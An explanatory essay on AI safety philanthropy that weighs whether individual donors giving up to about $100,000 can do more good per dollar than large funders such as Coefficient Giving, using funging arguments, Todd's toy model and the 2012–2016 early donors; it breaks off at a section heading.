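# Do small donors have an advantage over large funders in AI safety?

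## Who funds AI safety and what an advantage would mean

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Companies and governments pay for some of it. Independent research groups, think tanks, training programmes and advocacy organisations depend mostly on gifts, and most of that money comes from a handful of very rich people who give through professional grantmakers. Donors and grantmakers disagree about how much good this leaves for an individual with $5,000 or $50,000 to do. The professionals may have already funded everything good, or they may have missed opportunities that would let the individual do more with each dollar than they can.

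### The funders at the end of 2026

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, though Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* also reports more than $200 million from other donors that year, across all causes. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its giving to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion forecast for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

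Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, is the fullest public tally of the field. Manifund, a small funding platform, includes itself in the table and calls many of the numbers best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mostly for Good Ventures | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
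| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Organiser of grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform on which funders share evaluators and split grants | $0 | $45M |
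| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent grants | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | Smaller grant programmes | about $7M | about $33M |

(Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it adds up two public grant lists, which take in more than technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.)

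By the table's totals, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are inexact because some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants, and because some of the money goes to causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share of that fund's 2025 round at 86%. The size of the drop in 2026 also depends on an uncertain figure, the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 62%.

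Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times on the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing, reports that the Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which it gave away about $41 million. Since then it has approved $1 billion in grant commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing. It is hard to tell how much of this is for safety. Only one of the Foundation's three priority programmes, "AI resilience", is relevant, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits in community services, the arts and journalism. Manifund notes that by 1 November the Foundation had still not published a list of the resilience grants, worth more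 than $130 million, that it had described in June as nearly final.

The table also has fewer independent sources of money than rows. Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is paying $34 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Moskovitz is paying the other $29 million. Both men are also backing the first round of Lightcone Commons. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both fortunes depend heavily on the price of AI companies. If so, a crash in AI shares would affect several rows of the table at once.

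### How small is small?

From here on, "small donor" means an individual who gives up to about $100,000 a year of their own money. A medium donor gives roughly $100,000 to $2 million. A large funder is a foundation or adviser with professional staff that moves tens of millions a year or more.

Even donors classed as small give a lot by ordinary standards, and the writers who defend them mostly mean the larger ones, not somebody with $500. Kaufman (2024), in *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors*, addresses people who give $20,000 to $100,000 a year. *Four Perspectives on Small Donors in EA*, a short blog post on effective altruism (the movement that much of this money comes from), is about donors with "tens of thousands of dollars".

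By November 2026 BlueDot, a training organisation that started making grants at scale this year, had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. So a donor with $3,000 can pay for a whole small project, and a donor near the top of the small range can pay for somebody's career change. A donor with $500 will nearly always be adding to a budget that other people have mostly funded. Any advantage that depends on deciding whether a project gets funded therefore requires at least a few thousand dollars.

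How much donors give also determines who will help them. According to Manifund, Coefficient is looking for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, while Longview advises donors who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those giving $100,000. Kaufman complained in 2024 about not knowing of any service for smaller donors. Lightcone Commons has since begun accepting some of them, because it requires only a real chance that a funder will distribute $50,000 in the coming round. Someone giving $20,000 still has to choose a fund or do the research alone.

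### The last dollar and the missing gift

"Do small donors have an advantage?" can mean at least three things: whether a small gift does any good, whether it does as much good per dollar as the last dollar a large funder gives, or whether it does more. People switch between these meanings without noticing. A small donor has an advantage in the strict sense only if their $1,000 gift does more good than handing the $1,000 to Coefficient would, and showing that the gift is not wasted does not establish this.

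Small donors should be compared with a large funder's last, or marginal, dollar, because a sensible funder makes its best grants first. Suppose a large funder has $3 million and knows of four projects that cost $1 million each. Project A would produce 30 years of useful research, B 20, C 10 and D 8. The funder pays for A, B and C. Its average million buys 20 years of research, but its last million buys only 10. Its funding bar, the lowest value per dollar it will still pay for, is between 8 and 10 years per million.

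A donor now has $50,000 to give. At the funder's margin, $50,000 buys half a year of research, so the donor has an advantage only if the gift buys more than that. The donor gives to A, the best project on the list, where $50,000 nominally buys a year and a half. But A was already funded. If the funder responds by cutting its own grant to A by $50,000 and giving that money to D (donors call this funging), the gift has really bought a twentieth of D, or 0.4 of a year. This is the gift's counterfactual effect, meaning what happened with the gift minus what would have happened without it. The gift did some good, but slightly less than the funder's own last $50,000.

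Suppose instead that the donor knows a researcher the funder has never heard of, who would do one useful year of work for $50,000 and will otherwise take another job. The gift then adds a full year of useful work, twice the figure to beat. The researcher doesn't have to be a genius, because the work is only as good per dollar as project B. If another donor would have stepped in a month later, the gift's effect is instead a month's head start, plus whatever that donor does with the money saved.

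Coefficient sets an explicit funding bar for its global health and wellbeing teams. Each dollar must produce 1,000 units of benefit on Coefficient's own scale, according to a passage by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient reprinted in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Coefficient lowered the bar from about 2,000 as it increased its giving, so by its own measure, the last dollar there now has to do only about half as much good. AI safety has no agreed unit of benefit, and nobody can say how far the equivalent bar has moved while Coefficient's budget grew sixfold. If good projects have not multiplied as quickly as the money, it has become easier for small donors to do more good per dollar than Coefficient's last dollar does.

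The example makes an important simplification, which is that its funder knows every project and runs out of money. Coefficient Giving describes nearly the reverse, saying that it is limited mainly by staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, says that applicants would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. That is about $15,000 for every working hour, so a grantmaker would have to find, check and approve a $10,000 grant in 40 minutes to keep pace. A funder in that position will leave some small grants unmade even though they meet its standard, and this seems the best general reason to expect that small donors can find something worth funding. The reason isn't conclusive, because a large funder can also pay someone else to make the small grants. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and in September 2026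 it handed over its programme for people changing careers.

*Four Perspectives on Small Donors in EA* makes a stronger claim about scale, that a person with $10,000 should easily do more good per dollar, by their own values, than a person with $1 billion. The small donor has to find only one opportunity of that size, while the billionaire has to find 100,000. That is true, but the small donor still has to recognise a good opportunity and may have only a few evenings to look for one.

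One of the few estimates of the advantage's size comes from Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, written after Todd had served as a recommender in SFF's 2024 round. Todd estimated that groups in areas Good Ventures would not fund faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. Taken at face value, this means $10,000 to one of those groups did as much good as $15,000 to $30,000 at the ordinary margin. The estimate is one informed person's guess, given without any working, and it describes the market of two years ago. The multiple is also modest enough that a donor with a twofold advantage would lose all of it by picking half as well as a professional.

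### The claims and the objections

The arguments on both sides are specific enough to check, and the sections that follow test each of them on a real case.

The most modest claim is that small gifts help even where a large funder already pays. Todd points out that Good Ventures often supplied 80% of a grantee's budget, and argues that a donor who helps spread the risk of relying on one funder can do somewhat better per dollar than Good Ventures. *Four Perspectives* is mostly sceptical of this argument, which it tests with the example of a $1,000 gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley.

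An advantage could also come from timing. Organisations need months to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years. Coefficient Giving gives this as a reason for moving quickly itself. Giving early matters more if much more funding is on the way, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The donors who gave between 2012 and 2016, before the first large funding arrived, are an example of how giving early can turn out.

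Todd also thought that Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything urgent. Small donors could act as "angel donors" who find these opportunities early and pass them on to larger funders to scale up. The first funding of Timaeus, a research group, is one test of whether this happens. Large funders have since become faster. In 2026, Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation.

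Small donors may also have private knowledge that large funders lack. *Four Perspectives* suggests paying for career changes by people the donor knows. Kaufman accepts that grantmakers often know much less about the people behind a young project, but he is slightly worried that treating friends and colleagues as possible grantees does more social harm than good. The researcher Richard Ngo made donations based on personal knowledge in 2025.

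Kaufman's list includes work that could embarrass a large funder or its other grantees but that an individual can support with less risk. The groups that lost Good Ventures' support in 2024 are the obvious place to look for such work.

US law caps what one person may give to a political candidate, which favours numbers of donors over wealth. A billionaire can give a candidate no more directly than an engineer can, and *Four Perspectives* calls a $5,800 political donation the best its author ever made. Gifts to a 501(c)(3), the ordinary US charity, are tax-deductible, but the law limits its lobbying. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Alex Bores's congressional campaign tests the argument about caps, and METR, which evaluates AI models, tests a related argument about money free of conflicts of interest.

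The work of choosing well counts against these advantages. Kaufman's family had the freedom of independent donors but mostly gave to funds, because comparing the options is a lot of work and both adults had full-time jobs. *Four Perspectives* adds that anyone who thinks the large donors are strictly better judges may as well give them the money. The record of the Long-Term Future Fund, which took gifts of any size until it closed in August 2026, shows what donors got when they let others choose.

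A donor lottery is meant to solve this problem for small donors. Many people put money into a pot, one of them wins the right to direct all of it, and only the winner has to do the research. *Four Perspectives* supports the idea as a way to build up a sum worth spending time on. Kaufman would not want to leave a full-time job to make grants even after winning. He also notes that the organisation running the lottery has to approve the winner's choice, which can rule out the grants to individuals and other unusual projects that made independence attractive.

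## Adding $1,000 to a large funder's grant: the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The easiest way for a small donor to give is to look up a large funder's grants and add to one of them. Todd (2021), in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, defended this with the example of a $1,000 gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had recently given CHAI $11 million. By Todd's count, donors had committed about $50 billion to effective altruist causes, and some people had started to wonder whether their own gifts did any good.

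Good Ventures' grant record, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists $11,955,246 over five years, including a revision from April 2024. According to Open Philanthropy, the money was to let CHAI expand its research and its training of students. Spread evenly, the grant supplies about $2.4 million a year, or about $1,000 every four hours. Todd's point was that what matters is how much good the next $1,000 does, whoever gives it, rather than how small it is compared with the grant.

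### What happens to the $1,000

CHAI may end up with $1,000 more to spend. In that case, the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 Open Philanthropy gave CHAI, since it comes on top of that money. Alternatively, Open Philanthropy may see that CHAI needs less and give it $1,000 less in the next round. The gift has then been funged, and Open Philanthropy has another $1,000 to grant elsewhere within its longtermist budget (money set aside for protecting the long-run future, including work on AI safety).

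Todd thought the truth was probably a mixture, but the proportions don't matter if Open Philanthropy allocates its money well. Let *f* be the fraction of the gift that Open Philanthropy offsets by cutting its own grant, *a* the value of CHAI's last dollar, and *b* the value of a dollar spent on whatever Open Philanthropy funds with the savings. Each dollar of the gift is worth (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*. A funder that allocates its money well keeps *a* and *b* about equal, because otherwise it could do more good by moving money from one to the other. If both are 100, each dollar of the gift is worth 100 whatever *f* is. Open Philanthropy may not know how it will react to the gift, but the donor doesn't have to predict this.

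In the earlier example of four $1 million projects, a funged gift did slightly worse than the funder's last dollar because the next project on the list was noticeably weaker. When a funder has hundreds of grants to choose from, the drop in quality from one project to the next is much smaller, and Todd called the loss negligible in practice.

Todd found this encouraging. A person with $1,000 could get roughly the same return as a foundation full of professional researchers, with no work beyond reading its grants database. (Todd also credited Carl Shulman, another writer on philanthropy, with reaching the same conclusion by way of donor lotteries.)

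Open Philanthropy had committed the money for five years from January 2021, so a gift made that November was unlikely to reduce its funding until the next round, in about 2026. In the meantime, CHAI would have had an extra $1,000 to spend or save. Funging can take years, so a donor who sees a charity's budget rise by the full amount of the gift this year can't conclude that the large funder won't give less later.

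### Todd's toy model

Todd later extended the argument from one centre to the whole field, using invented numbers. In his example, the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) produces 1,000 units of value per dollar, the next $10 billion produces 100, the next $100 billion produces 10, and the next $1,000 billion produces 2. Todd called these returns "roughly logarithmic" because each of the first three tranches produces the same total, 1,000 billion units, although each is ten times as large as the one before.

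Donors already hold $10 billion, and more money arrives.

| Money | Where it goes | Value produced | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $10bn already held | $1bn at 1,000 and $9bn at 100 | 1,900bn units | 190 |
| An extra $1m from small donors | All of it at 100 | 100m units | 100 |
| An extra $10bn from a new very rich donor | $1bn at 100 and $9bn at 10 | 190bn units | 19 |

The small donors' million does less good per dollar than the average of the money given before it, but exactly as much as the large donors' last million. The new $10 billion averages only 19 units per dollar because it uses up the remaining 100-to-1 opportunities and then goes to much weaker ones. After that, another $1,000 from a small donor produces 10,000 units instead of 100,000, as does the large funder's last $1,000.

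In another version of the model, the large donors plan to spend their $10 billion evenly over ten years, at $1 billion a year. Small donors then arrive with $1 billion in total, so the best combined plan is to spend $1.1 billion a year. The small donors can give $100 million a year alongside the large ones, or they can give everything in the first year, in which case the large donors should give only $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. The early gift mostly displaces large donors' giving in the first year, but they spend that money later. Todd's argument therefore depends on large donors spending what they have saved.

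### The case against

One commenter found Todd's article too "feel good" and asked for an angstier one. A critic responded on 24 November 2021 with a red-team post, a deliberate attempt to break an argument, and proposed two questions to ask about any charity. If Open Philanthropy doesn't fund it, why think it is any good? If Open Philanthropy does fund it, why does it need more money from anyone else?

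The critic argued that answering these questions requires showing that some organisation is short of money, that more money would let it do more or better work, and that the existing large donors can't supply it. Showing that AI safety matters enormously isn't enough, because the large donors already think so. The critic also thought Open Philanthropy was unlikely to have missed much, since anyone with a good idea could post it on a public forum where its staff would see it. That is plausible for ideas, but less so for private knowledge about a particular person.

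Todd had suggested that longtermists could usefully spend another billion dollars on CEPI, a $3.5 billion vaccine programme. The critic asked why Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. If the staff were still evaluating it, the critic argued, a small gift would only bring the work forward by a few months, and a donor shouldn't rely on five minutes of thought to answer a question that was taking professionals so long. Todd replied that Open Philanthropy wasn't funding CEPI because it expected to find opportunities 10 to 100 times better in the coming years, so CEPI could fall short of its standard and still be worth funding.

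A large funder may also have reasons not to tell small donors what it intends to do. *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*, a post by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill the same funding gap. If either learns that the other will pay, they should keep their money for something else, so neither has an incentive to be honest. The critic compared large foundations to Bob and small donors to Alice, and inferred from these incentives that a foundation that wants small donors to keep giving has to keep its plans vague. The critic cited no case in which Open Philanthropy had misled anybody, but the incentives mean that a donor can't settle the CHAI question just by asking.

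Open Philanthropy knew about the problem. Its 2016 notes on a conversation with economist S. Nageeb Ali include the concern that donors would have less reason to give if Good Ventures filled whatever gaps they left. It had already considered an alternative called splitting, where the large funder commits to paying a fixed percentage of each year's gap, so that a small donor's dollar raises the charity's income by a full dollar. But *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that this can fail when an unfilled gap carries over into the next year.

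Suppose a charity needs $100,000 and the large funder pays half of the remaining gap each year. With no other donors, the funder pays $50,000 this year and $25,000 next year. If a small donor adds $10,000 this year, the remaining gap is $40,000 and the funder pays only $20,000 next year. So half of the gift replaces money the funder would have given next year. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman also disliked the adversarial thinking behind splitting, which guards against small donors withdrawing before they have shown any sign of doing so.

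### Does a small gift unlock a larger one?

Small donors sometimes hear that large funders won't supply more than half of a charity's budget. If that were a strict rule, it would give small donors an advantage, because $100 to a charity at the limit would let the funder add another $100. The belief has some basis, since by 2017 Open Philanthropy said it typically avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, so that grantees wouldn't depend on it too heavily. In 2015 it had written that it often filled a whole funding gap with a single grant.

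Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy later said in an interview that this was only a source of nervousness. Open Philanthropy provided more than half the funding for many effective altruist organisations, and sometimes 95%. It often based its "fair share" on its portion of all the money available for such work, which tended to come to about two thirds. Karnofsky thought small gifts had some multiplying effect, but less than one to one.

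One of Todd's commenters took the two-thirds figure to mean that each dollar from a small donor would unlock two more. By the same logic, a dollar given to a charity that gets 95% of its money from Open Philanthropy would unlock $19, which isn't plausible. A funder willing to pay 95% isn't waiting for small donors before it pays more. Todd similarly replied that Open Philanthropy might just fund all of the work if it seemed valuable enough.

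A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. Another commenter pointed out that if Open Philanthropy limited its grant to CHAI only because it wanted CHAI to have other donors, the next $1,000 should do more good than Open Philanthropy's last $1,000 there. Todd agreed that it could plausibly be "a little more effective". This is the only part of the exchange about CHAI that supports an advantage for small donors, and it depends on the extra assumption that the funder stopped before it ran out of good uses for the money.

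### Three ways a large funder might decide

The critic's most serious objection was to Todd's account of funging. It matters what Open Philanthropy does with the $1,000 it saves, and that depends on how it decides what to fund. The critic considered three possibilities.

Todd is right if Open Philanthropy has a fixed budget and funds the best projects it can find until the year's money is gone. The $1,000 saved at CHAI then pays for the next project on the list, which would otherwise have gone unfunded. The critic didn't believe that Open Philanthropy worked like this, because Todd himself estimated that the community was giving away only about 1% of its available capital each year. A funder with that much in reserve doesn't have to turn down a good project for lack of $1,000.

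The large funder might instead have a fixed bar and fund every project above it. Giving CHAI $1,000 less wouldn't lift any other project over the bar, so the money would stay in the endowment.

Open Philanthropy might instead be limited by staff time, and fund every excellent project that its staff manage to evaluate. The critic thought this was the most likely case, and it is just as bad for the CHAI donor. Open Philanthropy has already evaluated CHAI, so the gift saves its staff no time, and another $1,000 doesn't help a funder that hasn't had time to find somewhere to spend it. Topping up a project that Open Philanthropy already supports would therefore do no good, though giving to one it hasn't noticed still could.

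Todd replied that the fixed bar was the closest description, except that the bar moves. Large donors intend to give away most of their money eventually, so they set the bar by how much good they expect their last dollar to do. When more money arrives, they lower the bar slightly, though the adjustment may take several years. If so, a funder with a bar really has a fixed budget for the next few decades, and the $1,000 does get spent.

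One reader suggested to the critic that a funged gift is an investment managed by Open Philanthropy. The critic called this a good point, but thought it depended on how sure the donor is that Moskovitz will give the money away, and on whether the foundation will still share the donor's values by then. Some other billionaires who had made similar pledges didn't seem to be on track to fulfill them.

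For AI safety, the delay is a bigger problem than the risk of a broken pledge. Another commenter objected that waiting makes sense for malaria nets, where investments may grow faster than the cost of helping people, but not when advanced AI could arrive within a limited time. Private spending on AI research had been growing by 27% a year, and the commenter saw no sign that alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) was becoming easier nearly that fast. Todd's parity therefore holds only if the funder spends the money again before the critical period ends, because a dollar is worth very little after that.

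### After the last good hire

So far the trouble has been with *b*, the value of the money that Open Philanthropy gets back. A commenter on Todd's post questioned *a* as well. Most of a research organisation's budget goes on salaries. Suppose CHAI has hired everybody it thinks worth hiring, or as many people as its managers can supervise, and Open Philanthropy has paid for all of them. The next candidate may be far worse than the last, in which case the next dollar does far less good. If CHAI saves the money for next year, it needs less from next year's donors, and the same problem arises again. And if Open Philanthropy has given so much that its own last dollar was nearly wasted, a small donor's dollar that does only as much good is nearly wasted too.

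Todd answered that there are no sharp cut-offs. An organisation can nearly always use 1% more money, and even if one can't, the field as a whole can. Donors give around $400 million each year, so another $1,000 should do about as much good as the $1,000 before it. Todd also cited Open Philanthropy's belief that its marginal dollars did about seven times as much good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people.

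The commenter accepted this for global health but not for research. That seems fair, because the sevenfold estimate comes from global health, where there are always more people who need nets or medicine. It isn't evidence that there are always more good researchers to hire. Todd is right that returns diminish more smoothly across a field than within a single organisation, but they can still diminish quickly.

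The objection is weaker now because AI safety groups can spend money on more than extra staff. Coefficient Giving reports encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and for higher salaries to compete for talent. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. An organisation that can spend another $1,000 on computing time doesn't need to find another excellent candidate to use the money.

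Without the special case in which the funder deliberately stops short, Todd's argument gives the small donor parity at best. A gift that copies the large funder's choice can't do better than that choice, and it does worse if the funder has run out of good projects or has no time to spend what it saves. The size of the gift makes no difference to this: $100 and $100,000 added to the same grant both earn roughly the funder's marginal return, and only sums that are large beside the whole field's budget begin to push that return down. (Todd did argue that small donors can sometimes beat large ones, but by finding different things to fund.)

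### Which description fits in 2026?

The critic's guess about staff time looks more plausible for Coefficient Giving now than it did in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the recruitment post from May 2026, that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars will "just sit in an account for another year". 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient, reports in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that other major funders have also told it that a lack of staff limits their giving.

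A shortage of ready projects may be part of it. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy before it changed its name, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving. But Favaloro said that when the team looked for projects it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund ones it found.

Some readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that the shortage was real. One estimated that there was already a full-time grantmaker for every 28 people working on AI safety. Another posted a rejection email according to which the hiring round had drawn more than 1,500 applications. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient keeps its hiring bar high partly because managers' time is scarce too. Somebody thinking of topping up a Coefficient grant doesn't need to settle whether the shortage is unavoidable or Coefficient's own doing, because the money goes unspent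 either way.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including METR and the research training programme MATS. He asked why Coefficient didn't just give them the money if it had money to spare and too little time. Another reader noted that almost all of the five had received Coefficient money, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not as much as Alexander had in mind.

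Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good grantee might still have a gap, and they have different consequences for a small donor:

- **The grantee wants other funders.** Money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's, so a small gift really adds to the budget and may do slightly more good than Coefficient's last dollar.
- **The extra work is useful but below Coefficient's bar.** The gift still adds to the budget, but by Coefficient's reckoning it does less good than Coefficient's last dollar.
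- **The grantee has only recently found a use for more money.** Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months, so the gift helps until the next review, when Coefficient may take it into account and give less.
- **The grantee is waiting in the queue for renewal or expansion.** Here too the gift buys some time, and what happens afterwards depends on whether Coefficient has the staff to spend what it saves.

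The Survival and Flourishing Fund works differently. According to Manifund, the fund planned in its 2026 announcement to make $20 million to $40 million in grants. Tallinn's share of the main round is within that range, and Moskovitz's money came on top. A donor who plans to give a certain amount and has paid recommenders to rank the options is fairly close to having Todd's fixed budget. If small donors cover part of what a grantee needs before such a round, the funder can give the money it saves to the next applicant on the list. Lightcone Commons openly applies the same idea by letting funders who like the same project split its cost.

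Global health is even closer to what Todd had in mind. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announces a huge increase in Coefficient's giving and accepts that it will lower the value of GiveWell's marginal dollar. But Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding many more excellent opportunities than it can fund, and invites other donors to contribute.

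Coefficient's AI programme can expand its giving more easily than the critic thought Open Philanthropy could. It has roughly tripled its giving in a year, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Money it saves in 2026 may well go unspent for only a year or two, whereas in 2021 it might have gone unspent for ten. Even a short wait could greatly reduce the money's effect, though, if the expected AI wealth arrives in the meantime, and Chen notes that Anthropic has now gone public. In Todd's toy model, waiting until another $10 billion has arrived would reduce the effect of the $1,000 by nine tenths.

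A donor who wants to add $1,000 to a Coefficient grant should therefore ask the grantee why the gap exists. The grantee usually knows whether it has been turned down, is waiting for an answer or is looking for other donors, and it can say so even though it can't say what Coefficient plans to do next year.

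## Giving before large money arrives: 2012–2016 and 2026

A donor who tops up a large funder's grant does about as well as the funder at best, but one who pays for something years before the funder is ready to consider it might do much better. Individuals have had two good chances to give this early in AI safety. Between 2012 and about 2016, a handful of them funded organisations that Open Philanthropy wasn't yet willing to support. In 2026, the founders and staff of AI companies became rich enough to multiply the field's budget, but most of them can't give much of the money away yet.

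### The EA Giving Group

In 2012 Nick Beckstead, who later made grants for Open Philanthropy, started helping a private donor decide where to give. They met every three weeks and kept up with young organisations through people they knew. They gave through the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity whose holder recommends where the money goes). The donor, who has stayed anonymous, supplied the vast majority of the money.

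According to Beckstead's 2016 account, the largest recipients were the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, and 80,000 Hours, then part of the same organisation. Alongside them were the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, and Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to charity. The fund also backed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. Most of these organisations were young at the time. Only the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre worked directly on risks from AI, so the fund is better evidence about building a movement than about choosing safety research.

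Beckstead's public list of grants leaves out the amounts, but the EA Giving Group was for people with more than $500 to give. *EA Funds Beta Launch* (2017), which announced a simpler set of funds for the public, lists the lack of "a large minimum donation amount" as one of their advantages over the group. A public listing of individual gifts shows $20,000 from one outside contributor. It also shows about $94,000 and $38,000 from two people to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest AI safety organisation, so some people near the top of the small-donor range were also giving directly.

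### Why Open Philanthropy waited

Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised the fund, explained its opportunity in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* (2016). An individual who wants to fund something before a large funder does needs an explanation of why the large funder hasn't funded it already. Without one, the most likely reason is that the opportunity isn't very good.

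In 2015, Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund effective altruist organisations. Investigating grants outside its chosen areas took a lot of staff time, which it could spend on hiring programme officers instead. A single dominant funder might compromise the organisations' independence. Open Philanthropy would also have had trouble explaining which of the movement's views it shared. Other donors already knew the organisations well and could support them without most of these problems, and Karnofsky didn't think the opportunities were outstanding enough to outweigh them.

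AI risk was an unusual and controversial field that was hard to evaluate. Shulman had studied it for years and found that the evidence took a long time to communicate to others. How much the field mattered also depended on how much weight a funder gave to the distant future. GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's parent organisation, had already looked informally at MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) in 2012 and formed a negative view.

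The early donors had two advantages. Their overheads were low, because two people who meet every three weeks don't have to explain a grant to 20 colleagues or defend it in public. They also disagreed with the large funder about what mattered, and the large funder later moved towards their view. Low overheads are a lasting benefit of being small, but a donor who relies on disagreeing with a large funder has to be right about something that its professional staff have wrong.

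### What an early dollar is worth

The case for getting there first rests on diminishing returns. Suppose, much as in Todd's toy model, that the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its yearly budget *F*:

V = k ln *F*

Going from $5 million to $10 million a year then does as much good as going from $500 million to $1 billion. One more dollar adds k/*F*, the slope of the curve, so a marginal dollar loses 90% of its value if the budget grows tenfold and 99% if it grows a hundredfold. Shulman thought that growth of 10 to 100 times was possible in some of the smaller fields that Open Philanthropy was entering.

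One reason to wait is that a funder can learn which projects work. But to make up for tenfold growth, that learning would have to make each later dollar ten times as effective. Shulman argued that some money should go in while the field is small, but expected donors as a group to do most of their spending later, even under the best plan.

Giving early doesn't in itself favour small donors. Good Ventures had roughly $10 billion in 2016 and was saving almost all of it. It could have given to AI safety in 2012 and got the same benefit. Individuals had an advantage only because something kept Good Ventures from giving then.

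### Did the early donors beat the last dollar?

Shulman believed that some medium-sized donors had done more good per dollar than the "last dollar" of the largest ones. The early grants had paid to start and grow organisations when they urgently needed money, in areas that Open Philanthropy entered a few years later. Shulman thought the best size for a donor was somewhere between $100,000 and $100 million, large enough to justify serious research and small enough to avoid a big foundation's caution. Most of that range is above the medium donors in this comparison, and all of it is above the small ones.

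Shulman argued that giving early is plausibly worthwhile across a portfolio of such bets, because the first donors in a field get the easiest gains. But he warned that Open Philanthropy's later arrival does not prove the early donors were right. Open Philanthropy's last dollar will go out after years of further research, so it may be better spent than a dollar given in 2012, even if both go to the same field.

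There is another reason for caution, which is that the later funding wasn't an independent check. Beckstead had joined Open Philanthropy, and by 2016 it was making grants in these areas on Beckstead's recommendation. The same person had judged the organisations worth supporting twice, with different people's money. Shulman wasn't a detached observer either, having advised the EA Giving Group and consulted for the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, two of its main recipients. (Shulman disclosed all of this at the top of the post.)

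We lack evidence of what would have happened without the gifts. The early donors can claim a good share of what 80,000 Hours has done since 2013 if it would otherwise have closed that year, but they only made it stronger for a few years if other donors would have kept it going until Open Philanthropy arrived. Nobody has published the amounts or an estimate of the difference they made.

The end of the period is better documented. Beckstead wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy's entry into the field had made it harder to find opportunities as promising and neglected as before. Shulman, replying to a commenter who made a similar point, thought the early donors' advantage had declined but not collapsed. In 2017 Beckstead began managing two of the new public funds. By April 2018, according to a frustrated donor, each had made one grant, for a total of about $97,000, and the funds still held about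 $1.6 million. The donor also complained that Open Philanthropy could have made most of the grants Beckstead wanted to make. Beckstead now had more money and better information but could no longer find much to fund. Lack of time may have been the reason, since Beckstead had a demanding job, but the episode fits the view that much of the early donors' advantage had come from Open Philanthropy's absence.

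### What the earliest money bought

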